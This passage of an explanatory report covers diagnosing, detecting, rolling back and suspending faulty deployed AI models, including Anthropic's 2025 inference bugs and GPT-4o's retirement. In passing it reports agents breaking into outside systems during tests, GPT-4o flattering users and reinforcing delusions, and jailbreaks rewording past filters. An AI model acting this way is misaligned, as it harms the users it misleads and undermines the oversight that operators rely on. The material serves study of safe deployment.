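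| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rolled back on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing error sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, accidentally sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

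Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too. Some people therefore had a bad experience for a whole session while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the Claude Code users who sent requests during this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much less common on other companies' clouds, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

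The compiler fault was particularly hard to diagnose. Before sampling each token, the inference stack discards the least likely candidates and keeps a set whose probabilities usually add up to 99% or 99.9%. Claude models are too big for one chip, so tens of chips or more have to sort the probabilities together. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the stack sometimes dropped the most probable token on Google's TPU chips when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround.

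The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code for the chips, converted some steps to 32-bit for speed, so different steps could rank different tokens as most probable. In August 2025, Anthropic fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens quickly but approximately. For certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. If the shortcut drops a token with a 90% probability, a token that had a 2% chance now has a 20% chance.

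A bug at Anthropic appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced an approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

### Why the checks missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, speed measurements, spot checks by engineers and small canary groups. It concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. These evaluations also missed a decline in Claude's quality because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error can see the program fail and correct it, so the benchmark records a success even though a real user would have waited longer.

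A fault that affects few requests is also hard to see in an average. Suppose Sonnet 4 gives a bad answer to 5% of correctly routed requests and 15% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.08%. By the canary formula, a team would need about 1.2 million graded answers from before the fault and the same number from after it to detect that rise reliably. If 16% are misrouted, the rate reaches 6.6% and about 3,300 answers are enough. Comparing correctly routed requests with misrouted ones would need only about 140 answers from each group, but the team would have to record which type of server answered each request and think to split the results that way.

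Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the load balancing change, which looked like ordinary maintenance.

Anthropic caught part of the output corruption sooner. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice in which Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference stack for 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1, ending early on August 28. The dates match the corruption fault, which continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days.

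Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Loosening the rules would speed up debugging, but it would also let engineers read more conversations in which people share health problems or company secrets, and few of those people ever encounter such a fault.

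Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. It promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating user feedback while preserving privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The continuous tests address the routing error directly, but they would not necessarily have caught the Claude Code changes of 2026, which were in the product around the model.

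### Signals inside the company

Drift is a gradual or sudden decline in how well a deployed system does its job. A model can drift even if its weights stay the same, because users may start asking different things or a data source may change. On Google's podcast, Barnes said drift was familiar from older machine learning systems and advised teams to monitor as much as they can. However, every available signal can also change for reasons unrelated to the model, or stay the same when the model gets worse.

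The most direct check is to repeat the same evaluation on the live system. Barnes suggests that reliability engineers write a few queries aimed at the worst things that could go wrong and run them every time. Software projects don't always do this. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined coding agents whose new releases passed their functional tests but worked less well or less efficiently. One of them, Qwen Code CLI, had more than 300 automated tests, but none ran the agent on representative coding tasks.

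A model's test scores vary by chance even when the model hasn't changed. If a model gets 80% of questions right, its scores on two tests of 1,000 new questions each will differ by more than three points about one time in eleven. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends measuring this noise with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the model, not the AI judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

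Kaplan also trained two small open models on medical advice, part of it subtly harmful, to produce drift of a known strength, and found two ways an evaluation can miss it. First, in a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not move, although the models had clearly shifted on some of them. Second, the reasoning setting affected whether drift was visible. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its answers looked unaffected until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. If larger models behave similarly, a daily test at the default setting could pass while people who had turned reasoning down were getting worse answers. Kaplan tested only small models that he had altered on purpose, so his results are a reason to test several settings but do not prove that drift is hidden this way in commercial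 models.

A model can also behave differently in the chat app than through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The study ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the app and half through the API. GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. With GPT-5 the differences were smaller, and behavior was worse in the app. A team that runs its daily tests only through the API could therefore think the app behaves better or worse than it does.

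User ratings come from the real product, but only from people who choose to rate. Suppose 5% of users are dissatisfied, and 5% of dissatisfied users press a rating button, compared with 1% of satisfied users. About 21% of ratings will be negative. If a redesign then makes satisfied users half as likely to press the button, the negative share rises to about 34% without any change in the model. Ratings can also improve when a model gets worse, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. They may be more useful for diagnosing a change than for detecting one. At Anthropic, reporting a bad answer makes it easier for engineers to look at that conversation.

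Complaints on social media arrive quickly, and in August 2025 they were justified. But Willison observed that complaints about declining quality are often unfounded, and a rumor that a model has become worse can make people blame it for mistakes it had always made. Complaints also give little information about the cause. A developer can make them more useful by keeping one timeline of every change to the service, including routine ones, and checking each rise in complaints against it.

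Classifier trigger rates come from all the traffic that a classifier checks and need no user to act. Barnes's example is a filter that blocks 5% of traffic and suddenly starts blocking 10%, in which case something has probably changed. Engineers can sample the blocked items for false alarms, and narrow down the cause by comparing three rates, where the third comes from running a stored set of old messages through the current classifiers:

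| Requests blocked | Answers blocked | Old messages blocked | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | Same as before | Users are asking different things, or someone is attacking the service |
| Same as before | More | Same as before | The model, its prompt or the inference stack has changed |
| More | More | More | The classifiers have changed |

Safety classifiers look for dangerous content, though, so worse code or stray Thai characters would probably not have changed how often they triggered. Other tools could count some of those faults. Anthropic's notice about Opus 4.1 mentioned malformed responses and problems with tool calling in Claude Code, and a harness can count the tool calls it cannot parse.

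A developer can also have a model read conversations and report only totals, so that no employee sees what any one person wrote. This can reveal a problem that no test covers, but the privacy protection limits what engineers can learn. If the system reports only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, a fault that affects 500 people never appears. Engineers who see a problem becoming more common still lack the conversations they need to reproduce it. Outsiders can't check the totals either. Kirgis and colleagues note that independent evaluators have to accept at face value the usage analyses that OpenAI and Anthropic publish.

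### Finding the cause

Once a signal changes, engineers need the full context that the model received, which Barnes wanted them to be able to read. It may contain conflicting instructions or material from a data source that distracted the model. It also contains the user's documents and earlier conversations, so reading it raises the same privacy problem. A partial solution is to log the prompt version, server type, settings and data sources behind every answer, and keep the text itself only when a user reports a problem. In August 2025, such a log could have shown which answers came from the wrong servers.

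Whether the input or the model is at fault also determines the repair. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that corrupted data and a real change in the world can look the same to software that watches only the error rate. Retraining helps with a real change, but after a corruption it teaches the model the corrupted data. They also check the quality of the inputs, which they can do without waiting for correct answers. Before editing a chatbot's prompt or model, for example, a team could check whether its search tool has started to return empty pages.

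### Detecting changes from outside

Companies and researchers that use a model through an API have much less information than its developer, and providers don't always announce changes. Several research teams have built tests to detect them.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detect changes in a model by sending it the single letter "x" and requesting one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary between identical requests, partly because chips process each request alongside different ones, so the method compares averages over many requests. In tests on five small open models, it could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that compare the text of answers.

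The team monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. All but three of the changes were to models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The team had no independent record of real changes, so it counted only very large jumps. When it asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

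OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. If they had changed at the study's average rate, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%, so OpenAI seems to have kept these models more stable than most providers did. The method works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of reachable endpoints did.

A second method needs only the text of the reply. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts that make a model almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two tokens. Suppose the two tokens have equal scores and a small change to the model raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the split between the tokens becomes about 51 to 49, which is hard to distinguish from an even one. At a temperature of 0.01, it becomes about 99 to 1, and a few requests are enough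 to detect the change. The researchers found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints.

A separate monitoring run, set up before that search, checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched a public changelog, which showed that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one. This works out to about 2.4 changes a year per endpoint, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study, but the two studies watched different endpoints with different methods.

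Neither method shows whether a change made the answers better or worse, and many detected changes, such as a move to new chips, may be harmless. The cheap tests are most useful for deciding when to run a fuller evaluation. *You've Changed* (2025), which applies a statistical test to samples of generated text, suggests that developers share the cost through community-run observatories.

Kirgis and colleagues measured behavior directly by testing GPT-5's API version in early October 2025 with the same 14 opening prompts that one of them had used in mid-August. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behavior, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was reversed. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but GPT-4o's results hardly changed over the same period, which makes a fault in the test less likely. GPT-5's API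 name ended in "latest", and Kaplan notes that a provider can point such a name at a newer version. Customers thus had some warning that the model might change, but not of when or how it did.

A provider may also replace the model for only some requests, for instance by sending a tenth to a cheaper one. This is hard to detect because honest providers also differ in their temperature settings and default prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, first adjusts for such differences across a whole batch of answers, then counts the individual answers that still look unlikely to have come from the advertised model.

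In simulated audits, each using 200 requests and costing less than 16 cents, the detection method wrongly flagged any of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting it almost always missed the previous release of the same model, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers.

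Anthropic's routing error was a partial fault of this kind, and outside monitoring would probably have missed it at first. The method that looks for undecided prompts sends about 15 requests a day to each endpoint. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, there is an 11% chance that any of the 15 reaches a wrong server. Even at 16%, only two or three would, and the researchers counted a change only if it altered about half of the output or more for at least four days. *API-TAIL* is designed to detect partial faults, but it needs a copy of the model's weights to judge which answers are unlikely. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so only Anthropic could run that test on Claude.

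## Rolling back a model

Once a team has traced a fault to a new version, it can roll back. This usually takes minutes for the price service but can take hours or days for a model, and rolling back a model repairs less of the damage.

### Conditions for a rollback

A rollback works only if the old version still runs, so the team has to keep the old program, its settings and everything else it depends on. If another team has since changed an internal service that the old program calls, the program may crash at startup.

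The old version also has to be able to read the data that the new one has written. Suppose the new price service stores prices in cents, while the old one used dollars. After a rollback, a $19.99 shirt would cost $1,999. Engineers avoid this by first releasing a version that reads both formats but still writes dollars. They start writing cents only when that version is running everywhere, so the version they roll back to can always read the stored prices.

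To roll back, a team needs enough hardware to run the old model. If the old model takes 30% more compute per answer than its successor, a service that keeps its chips 85% busy with the new model would need about 110% of those chips to handle the same traffic with the old one. It would have to limit usage or find more chips.

A model's behavior depends on more than its weights. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), a proposal for language models with replaceable external memories, notes that restoring old behavior also requires the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), the same settings for choosing tokens and the same computing conditions. Returning to older Claude weights in August 2025 would not have fixed Anthropic's faults, which were in the inference stack.

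Rolling back an agent involves more than restoring the earlier model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a recovery procedure that the team has tested in advance, instead of an informal instruction to restore an earlier prompt. The procedure may have to cover the old configuration, feature flags, tool versions and routing, as well as any steps for converting stored memories. A team could rehearse it by rolling back a healthy service when traffic is low and timing the rollback.

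### Repair times by layer

On Google's podcast, the two members of the Gemini safety team gave rough times for different repairs:

| Repair | Time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for the exact wording of a jailbreak | Minutes | Any rewording gets past it |
| New system instructions, or new rules for a classifier that is itself a language model | More or less immediate | The model may not follow the instructions, and attackers may trick the classifier |
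| Targeted training on a narrow subject or behavior | A couple of hours, plus a couple more to deploy | The team has to know what to correct |
| Post-training patch | Weeks | Engineers have to design the training and build the data sets |

Most of the weeks in the last row go into preparation, since the training itself is short. Tiengo Ferreira said that the release alone takes several hours or days, depending on the model. A rollback skips preparation and training but still requires a release, which is consistent with the roughly 24 hours OpenAI needed to undo the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

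An invented example shows where the hours go. A service runs a model on 10,000 servers and reloads 500 at a time, so that 95% of them keep answering. Each batch needs 30 minutes to finish its current work, load the old weights and pass a check:

$$\frac{10{,}000}{500} \times 30 \text{ minutes} = 600 \text{ minutes} = 10 \text{ hours}$$

During those ten hours, the faulty version handles half of the traffic on average. For the chatbot with 12 billion requests a week, about 357 million requests would reach the faulty version after the team had decided to withdraw it.

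Reloading 2,000 servers at a time would cut the rollback to 2.5 hours, but it would take a fifth of the capacity out of use, which few services can spare at busy times. Keeping the old model loaded on a second full set of servers would cut the rollback to minutes but double the hardware cost. Catching the fault early is much cheaper, because if only 10% of the servers have the new version, the rollback takes two batches and one hour. If the fault has already reached every server, the team can add a filter or edit the system prompt within minutes to limit the harm during the reload.

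### Going back or patching forward

A rollback also gives up the new version's improvements. Suppose the old model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 840, because it fixes 60 errors and makes 20 new ones. Rolling back would remove the 20 new errors but bring back the 60 old ones. That would be worse if all errors matter equally, but possibly better if the 20 new errors concern drug doses.

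Sending only the riskiest requests to the old model may bring little benefit. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested this on updates of small open models, diverting the 10% of requests whose answers seemed most likely to have become worse. On one set of math problems, the better of two warning signals caught 40% of the questions that the new model had started to get wrong. There was still no clear net gain, because the old model failed some diverted questions that the new one would have answered correctly. Diversion clearly improved results for only one of the three updates discussed in detail, by 1.8 points on a coding test. The best signals were also chosen after the results were known, so a live service would probably do worse.

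Patching a model instead of rolling it back can also make it worse. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that keeps retraining small language models to correct their mistakes. On a test of sorting user requests by purpose, the system added 17 training examples aimed at two remaining failures, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. It then went back to the earlier model instead of adding more examples.

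Sadeghian and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, though with small classifiers and not language models. They used 13 streams of changing data, including electricity, airline and weather records. Eight streams were real, and the other five were made by injecting changes or corrupted inputs into real ones. In the main experiment, the correct answers arrived 800 predictions late.

The most elaborate of the seven policies compared could continue, retrain, raise an alert while keeping the current model, or roll back. It retrained only after it had detected a change, collected enough correct answers and measured a loss of accuracy. The retrained model first received a fifth of the traffic and later all of it. The policy restored the old model if the new one fell behind it by a set margin, did worse than always guessing the most common answer, or was receiving corrupted inputs. Each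 correct prediction added a point to a policy's score. Retraining deducted points, and a rollback deducted a fifth as many.

The elaborate policy with rollback did not win everywhere, although the researchers had expected it to. When the penalty for retraining was no more than that for one wrong prediction, simple policies that retrained on a schedule or at every detected change had the highest average score on every stream. The policy with rollback did better when the penalty was high. On four streams, it beat both kinds of frequent retraining, and also beat doing nothing, over a clear range of penalties. The widest range in proportion ran from about 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retraining.

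Rollback also failed the test designed to show its value, in which the researchers corrupted the inputs too subtly for the automatic checks to detect. The policy rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but it ended about 25,800 points behind plain retraining, or nearly 5% of the stream's 539,383 predictions. This was partly because its cautious rules gave each new model about 30% fewer training examples.

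The study suggests that rollback suits faults that take a lot of work to repair. A post-training patch can take weeks, but rewording a system prompt takes little work, so a team with a bad prompt may do better to correct it than to restore an old one. It is unknown whether the exact figures for the streams apply to chatbots.

A team also has to decide when to try again after a rollback. In all 30 runs of one follow-up experiment, a policy that waited a fixed 5,000 predictions was still waiting when a real change arrived. A policy that resumed as soon as the corrupted inputs had cleared was ready every time and reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the fixed wait. The researchers built this data stream to bring out the difference after an earlier one had shown none, so the size of the gain means little. It is still sensible to resume when the cause of the problem has cleared. If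 a team rolled back a chatbot because its search tool was returning empty pages, it can restore the new version once the tool works, but waiting will not improve a version that flattered people.

Finally, a team can reverse only a fault it has noticed. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested automatic rollback on robot software by deliberately damaging three updates in each run. The system restored the previous version when performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. It caught all three damaged updates in three runs but none in a fourth, where the declines stayed within 15%. A check before release rejected all twelve damaged updates. Rollback is therefore a poor substitute for checking updates before release, particularly for models, whose performance often declines only slightly.

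### What a rollback does not restore

Rolling back a model cannot retract information that the faulty version has already disclosed. The developer can use logs to identify who received that information, unless it has agreed to store nothing for that customer.

Rolling back a model also doesn't undo the actions an agent has already taken. If a faulty agent paid the wrong supplier, the company has to request a refund, which engineers call a compensating transaction. Other actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email or showing someone a document. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying the irreversible actions before an update goes live and controlling those more strictly. For example, a new version might be allowed to draft payments but need a person's approval to send them until it has passed its soak period.

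After a rollback, stored memories can carry a fault over to the restored model. For example, if a flattering model saved a note that a user's business plan is brilliant, the restored model may treat the note as fact and keep encouraging the plan. Earlier messages in an open conversation can have the same effect, because they are also part of the restored model's input.

The developer could restore a copy of the memory from before the faulty release, but this would also erase accurate information the user has given since, such as a new allergy. It could instead tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date, but the model would still see the later text and might not follow the instruction. *ChronoMem* (2026) compares these approaches, including a version in which the model sees the full history but must answer "as if" the later part had never happened. A simpler precaution is to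 label each memory with the model version that wrote it, so engineers can review or delete only the suspect ones.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, it cannot recall them. It can publish a corrected model and ask people to switch, but copies of the faulty one will keep running.

Customers' software may also break. A company that has rewritten its prompts for a new model, or started sending it documents too long for the old one, has to undo those changes when the developer restores the old model. Developers reduce the problem by offering dated snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model that customers can keep using until they are ready to switch. Snapshots help more with planned changes than with emergencies in which the developer has to withdraw a dangerous snapshot at once.

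### Old versions with weaker safeguards

The old version may have the faults the update was meant to correct. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that automatic rollback in fields such as credit or healthcare can silently restore a model with known deficiencies, and recommend keeping a person involved. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when the version it restored was also somewhat sycophantic.

Restoring an old model also reopens any jailbreaks that the new model fixed, and attackers can reuse the ones already shared online. The developer can keep the current safety classifiers in front of the old model because they sit outside its weights. The classifiers may work less well on a model that words its answers differently, so the team should test the combination before it needs to roll back.

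A team can record the known faults of each old version and mark some versions as unfit to restore. If the most recent safe version is three releases back, rolling back loses more improvements, and the team will want to know this before an emergency. If no earlier version is safe enough, the team has to patch the current one or switch it off.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users can also force a developer to restore an older model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with the option to choose a model. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

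After GPT-5's troubled launch, Altman acknowledged technical problems that had made the model seem "way dumber", according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. Users in a Reddit discussion with him called its writing sterile. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reported that OpenAI responded to the complaints within 24 hours by letting Plus subscribers choose GPT-4o again. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities.

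GPT-4o evidently still ran, and OpenAI had enough capacity to offer it to paying customers, so a rollback was feasible. OpenAI restored it because customers demanded it, even though it was less safe than GPT-5 and, by the company's own account, much more sycophantic.

People protested GPT-4o's removal for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the protest and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them, or 27%. Other people complained that they had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building procedures around its answers, and that its removal without warning made that effort worthless. A software customer would make the same complaint about a rollback.

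On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate demand, because free users had lost access in August, as Mint's *OpenAI accused of 'betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* noted. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o.

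The second removal also drew protests. More than 20,000 people signed a petition, and some users in China wrote to OpenAI's investors, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It had given two weeks' notice and had a warmer replacement ready, neither of which was true in August.

In a study described in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined how users react to such changes. They analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, the arrival of GPT-5 and a February 2023 change that abruptly removed erotic roleplay from Replika, an AI companion app, after an Italian regulator had raised concerns about minors. The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT and from 13% to 38% for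 Replika. Users of both described their chatbot as gone or as having become someone else. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts about such a loss and 20% of the Replika ones also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These numbers measure distress expressed in posts, without clinical assessments. People who post on Reddit are also more likely to be heavy users. Some of the negative posts about ChatGPT were probably ordinary complaints about a worse product, because GPT-5 had technical faults in its first days. The larger rise for Replika fits its focus on intimate relationships, but that update also came without warning, and two cases are too few to separate these causes.

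De Freitas does not consider attachment to an AI harmful in itself, and thinks it can make people more resilient, but he sees a danger that the company's decisions can then hurt them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If that is right, developers may find it hardest to withdraw the versions they have most reason to withdraw.

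A developer can make the change less painful without keeping the old model forever. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that no companion platform had deliberately designed how users' relationships with chatbots should end. Notice and a chance to say goodbye would suit a planned retirement, but a developer may have to withdraw a dangerous model before offering either. OpenAI already lets Enterprise and Edu customers keep selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

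After February, developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but the later version that many people missed had no dated snapshot. The existing snapshots are also being retired. The earliest was due to end on October 23, 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14, 2027, as the date GPT-4o leaves the API. In October, a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the weights, without the training data or methods, so that the company would no longer have to run the model itself. His supporters could then keep using GPT-4o indefinitely, though it would still tend to flatter users.

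## Designing an emergency suspension

A rollback needs an older version that is safe enough to run. When no such version exists, or nobody knows yet what went wrong, the developer can use an emergency suspension, also called a kill switch, to turn off a model or one of its features before anyone has a fix. For the price service, a rollback brings back last week's program, while a suspension replaces the prices with a notice that they are unavailable, which annoys shoppers but keeps them from paying the wrong price.

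A suspension can be much faster than a rollback, because servers can refuse requests without loading old weights. But everyone who relies on the model loses service at once, unless the developer has prepared a substitute.

### From one account to the whole model

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy worked out a plan for such emergencies early on. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, grouped the available measures into five classes:

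| Class | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Ban certain accounts, or keep access only for approved customers | Attackers can open new accounts or steal approved ones |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, or of apps built on the model | One dangerous answer may be enough |
| Limits on features | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can read at once, stop customers from retraining it | Some attacks get past the filter |
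| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | The developer has to know what customers are doing |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut power to its servers, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Every legitimate user loses the service |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and people use the extra capacity to run agents that try to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, then spends several months identifying the culprits before raising it again.

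Most of the advice concerns preparation. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to list the dangers they foresee, decide which warning signs should trigger which measure, and write down who makes each decision. Contracts should warn customers that the developer may cut off access. One team should own the whole process, perhaps a security operations center, which monitors a company's systems for attacks around the clock. These measures don't work on a model whose weights are public or stolen, and a partner company that hosts its own copy has to agree in advance to suspend it when the developer says so.

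Some of these measures have since become routine. Fable 5 already sends blocked requests to a weaker model, in effect suspending one ability for one request. In other ways, the 2023 plan now looks too narrow. It begins at deployment, but agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, so research clusters need an off switch too. The plan also treats the decision to stop as mainly the company's, though governments have since acquired powers of their own.

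### When stopping pays

Let $C$ be the cost of a stop, $H$ the harm that might occur, and $\Delta p$ the amount by which the stop lowers the probability of that harm. Stopping pays on average when

$$\Delta p \times H > C \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad \Delta p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If stopping for a day costs $20 million and would prevent $2 billion in harm, it is worth stopping once the probability of that harm exceeds 1%. A team that waits until it is fairly sure of the danger will therefore wait much too long.

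A decision to suspend a model should depend on how much stopping would reduce the probability of harm, which can be much less than the probability of harm itself. Suppose there is a 3% chance that someone will use the model for a $2 billion attack today, but a two-in-three chance that the attacker could do the same with a rival's model. Stopping then reduces the chance of the attack by only one percentage point, so the decision is a toss-up if stopping costs about $20 million.

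The calculation also depends on whose losses count. If customers lose $30 million a day on top of the company's $20 million, the threshold rises to 2.5%. If the company counts only its own losses and expects to pay for a tenth of the damage, its threshold is 10%, ten times what it would be if it counted all the damage. This is the strongest reason to set the rule in advance, or to give someone outside the company a say.

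A partial suspension is often better than a full one. Suppose the chance of harm today is 1.5%, and a full stop would remove all of it. The expected benefit is $30 million, or $10 million after the cost of stopping. If the attack depends mostly on one tool, switching off that tool might cost $2 million and reduce the chance of harm by 1.2 percentage points, for a net benefit of $22 million.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, but the rule still helps compare measures and show how unequal the two costs are.

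### Scope and trigger

A developer can limit a suspension to certain users or uses only if it can identify them. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because a US order barred foreign nationals from using it and the company could not check nationality in real time. Engineers have to build and test narrower switches beforehand, with a separate flag for each tool, customer type and product.

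Narrow switches can also fail against a capable attacker. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping a model available to approved customers while it repairs a broken filter. It decides against this because the attackers, helped by a leaked rival model, could hack into the approved accounts. If the cause is unknown, it makes sense to stop broadly first and restore each part as engineers rule it out as the cause.

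The trigger can be a number, a person's judgment or both. A numeric trigger is quick, but it has to measure the right thing. In a third scenario, a company's system cuts off most customers when more than 3% of answers get a bad rating. Only about a tenth of the faulty answers reach a person who could rate them, because the rest go straight into other software. If the 3% refers to all answers, the system would act only after about 30% of them were faulty. A trigger based on checking the answers directly would fire much earlier.

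Automatic triggers suit irreversible harms, such as releasing the design of a pathogen or letting a copy of the weights leave the company. O'Brien and colleagues also want people to be able to act, because automatic triggers cover only the dangers that someone anticipated.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A newly discovered jailbreak is one of the most likely reasons to suspend a model, but until 2026 developers had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early version of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

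The level comes from adding scores for the four criteria that Anthropic had proposed in June: capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. If a jailbreak gives an attacker no capability gain, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair was likely soon, or if the jailbreak became worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

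Anthropic means each level to be several times as serious as the one below, which connects the scale to the stopping rule. Suppose the factor is five, a critical jailbreak threatens $2 billion of harm, and a day's stop still costs $20 million:

| Level | Assumed harm | Averted probability that justifies a day's stop |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-4, critical | $2 billion | 1% |
| CJS-3, high | $400 million | 5% |
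| CJS-2, medium | $80 million | 25% |
| CJS-1, low | $16 million | None, since the stop costs more than the harm |

The dollar figures are invented, and Anthropic has not tied any level to a suspension. It has promised only to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, which would be a very late point to trigger a suspension.

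Another weakness of the scale is that capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. That is reasonable for old flaws, but if several companies release equally capable models with similar weaknesses, each can point to the others and score its own jailbreak at zero. Suspending any one model would avert little, and nothing in the scale prompts the companies to suspend their models together.

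Critics have also asked who should write the standard. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Anthropic as bidding to set rules for the entire industry. The company has a stake in the definition because it argued that weaker models could do everything the June jailbreak had unlocked, which would probably put the jailbreak at CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale.

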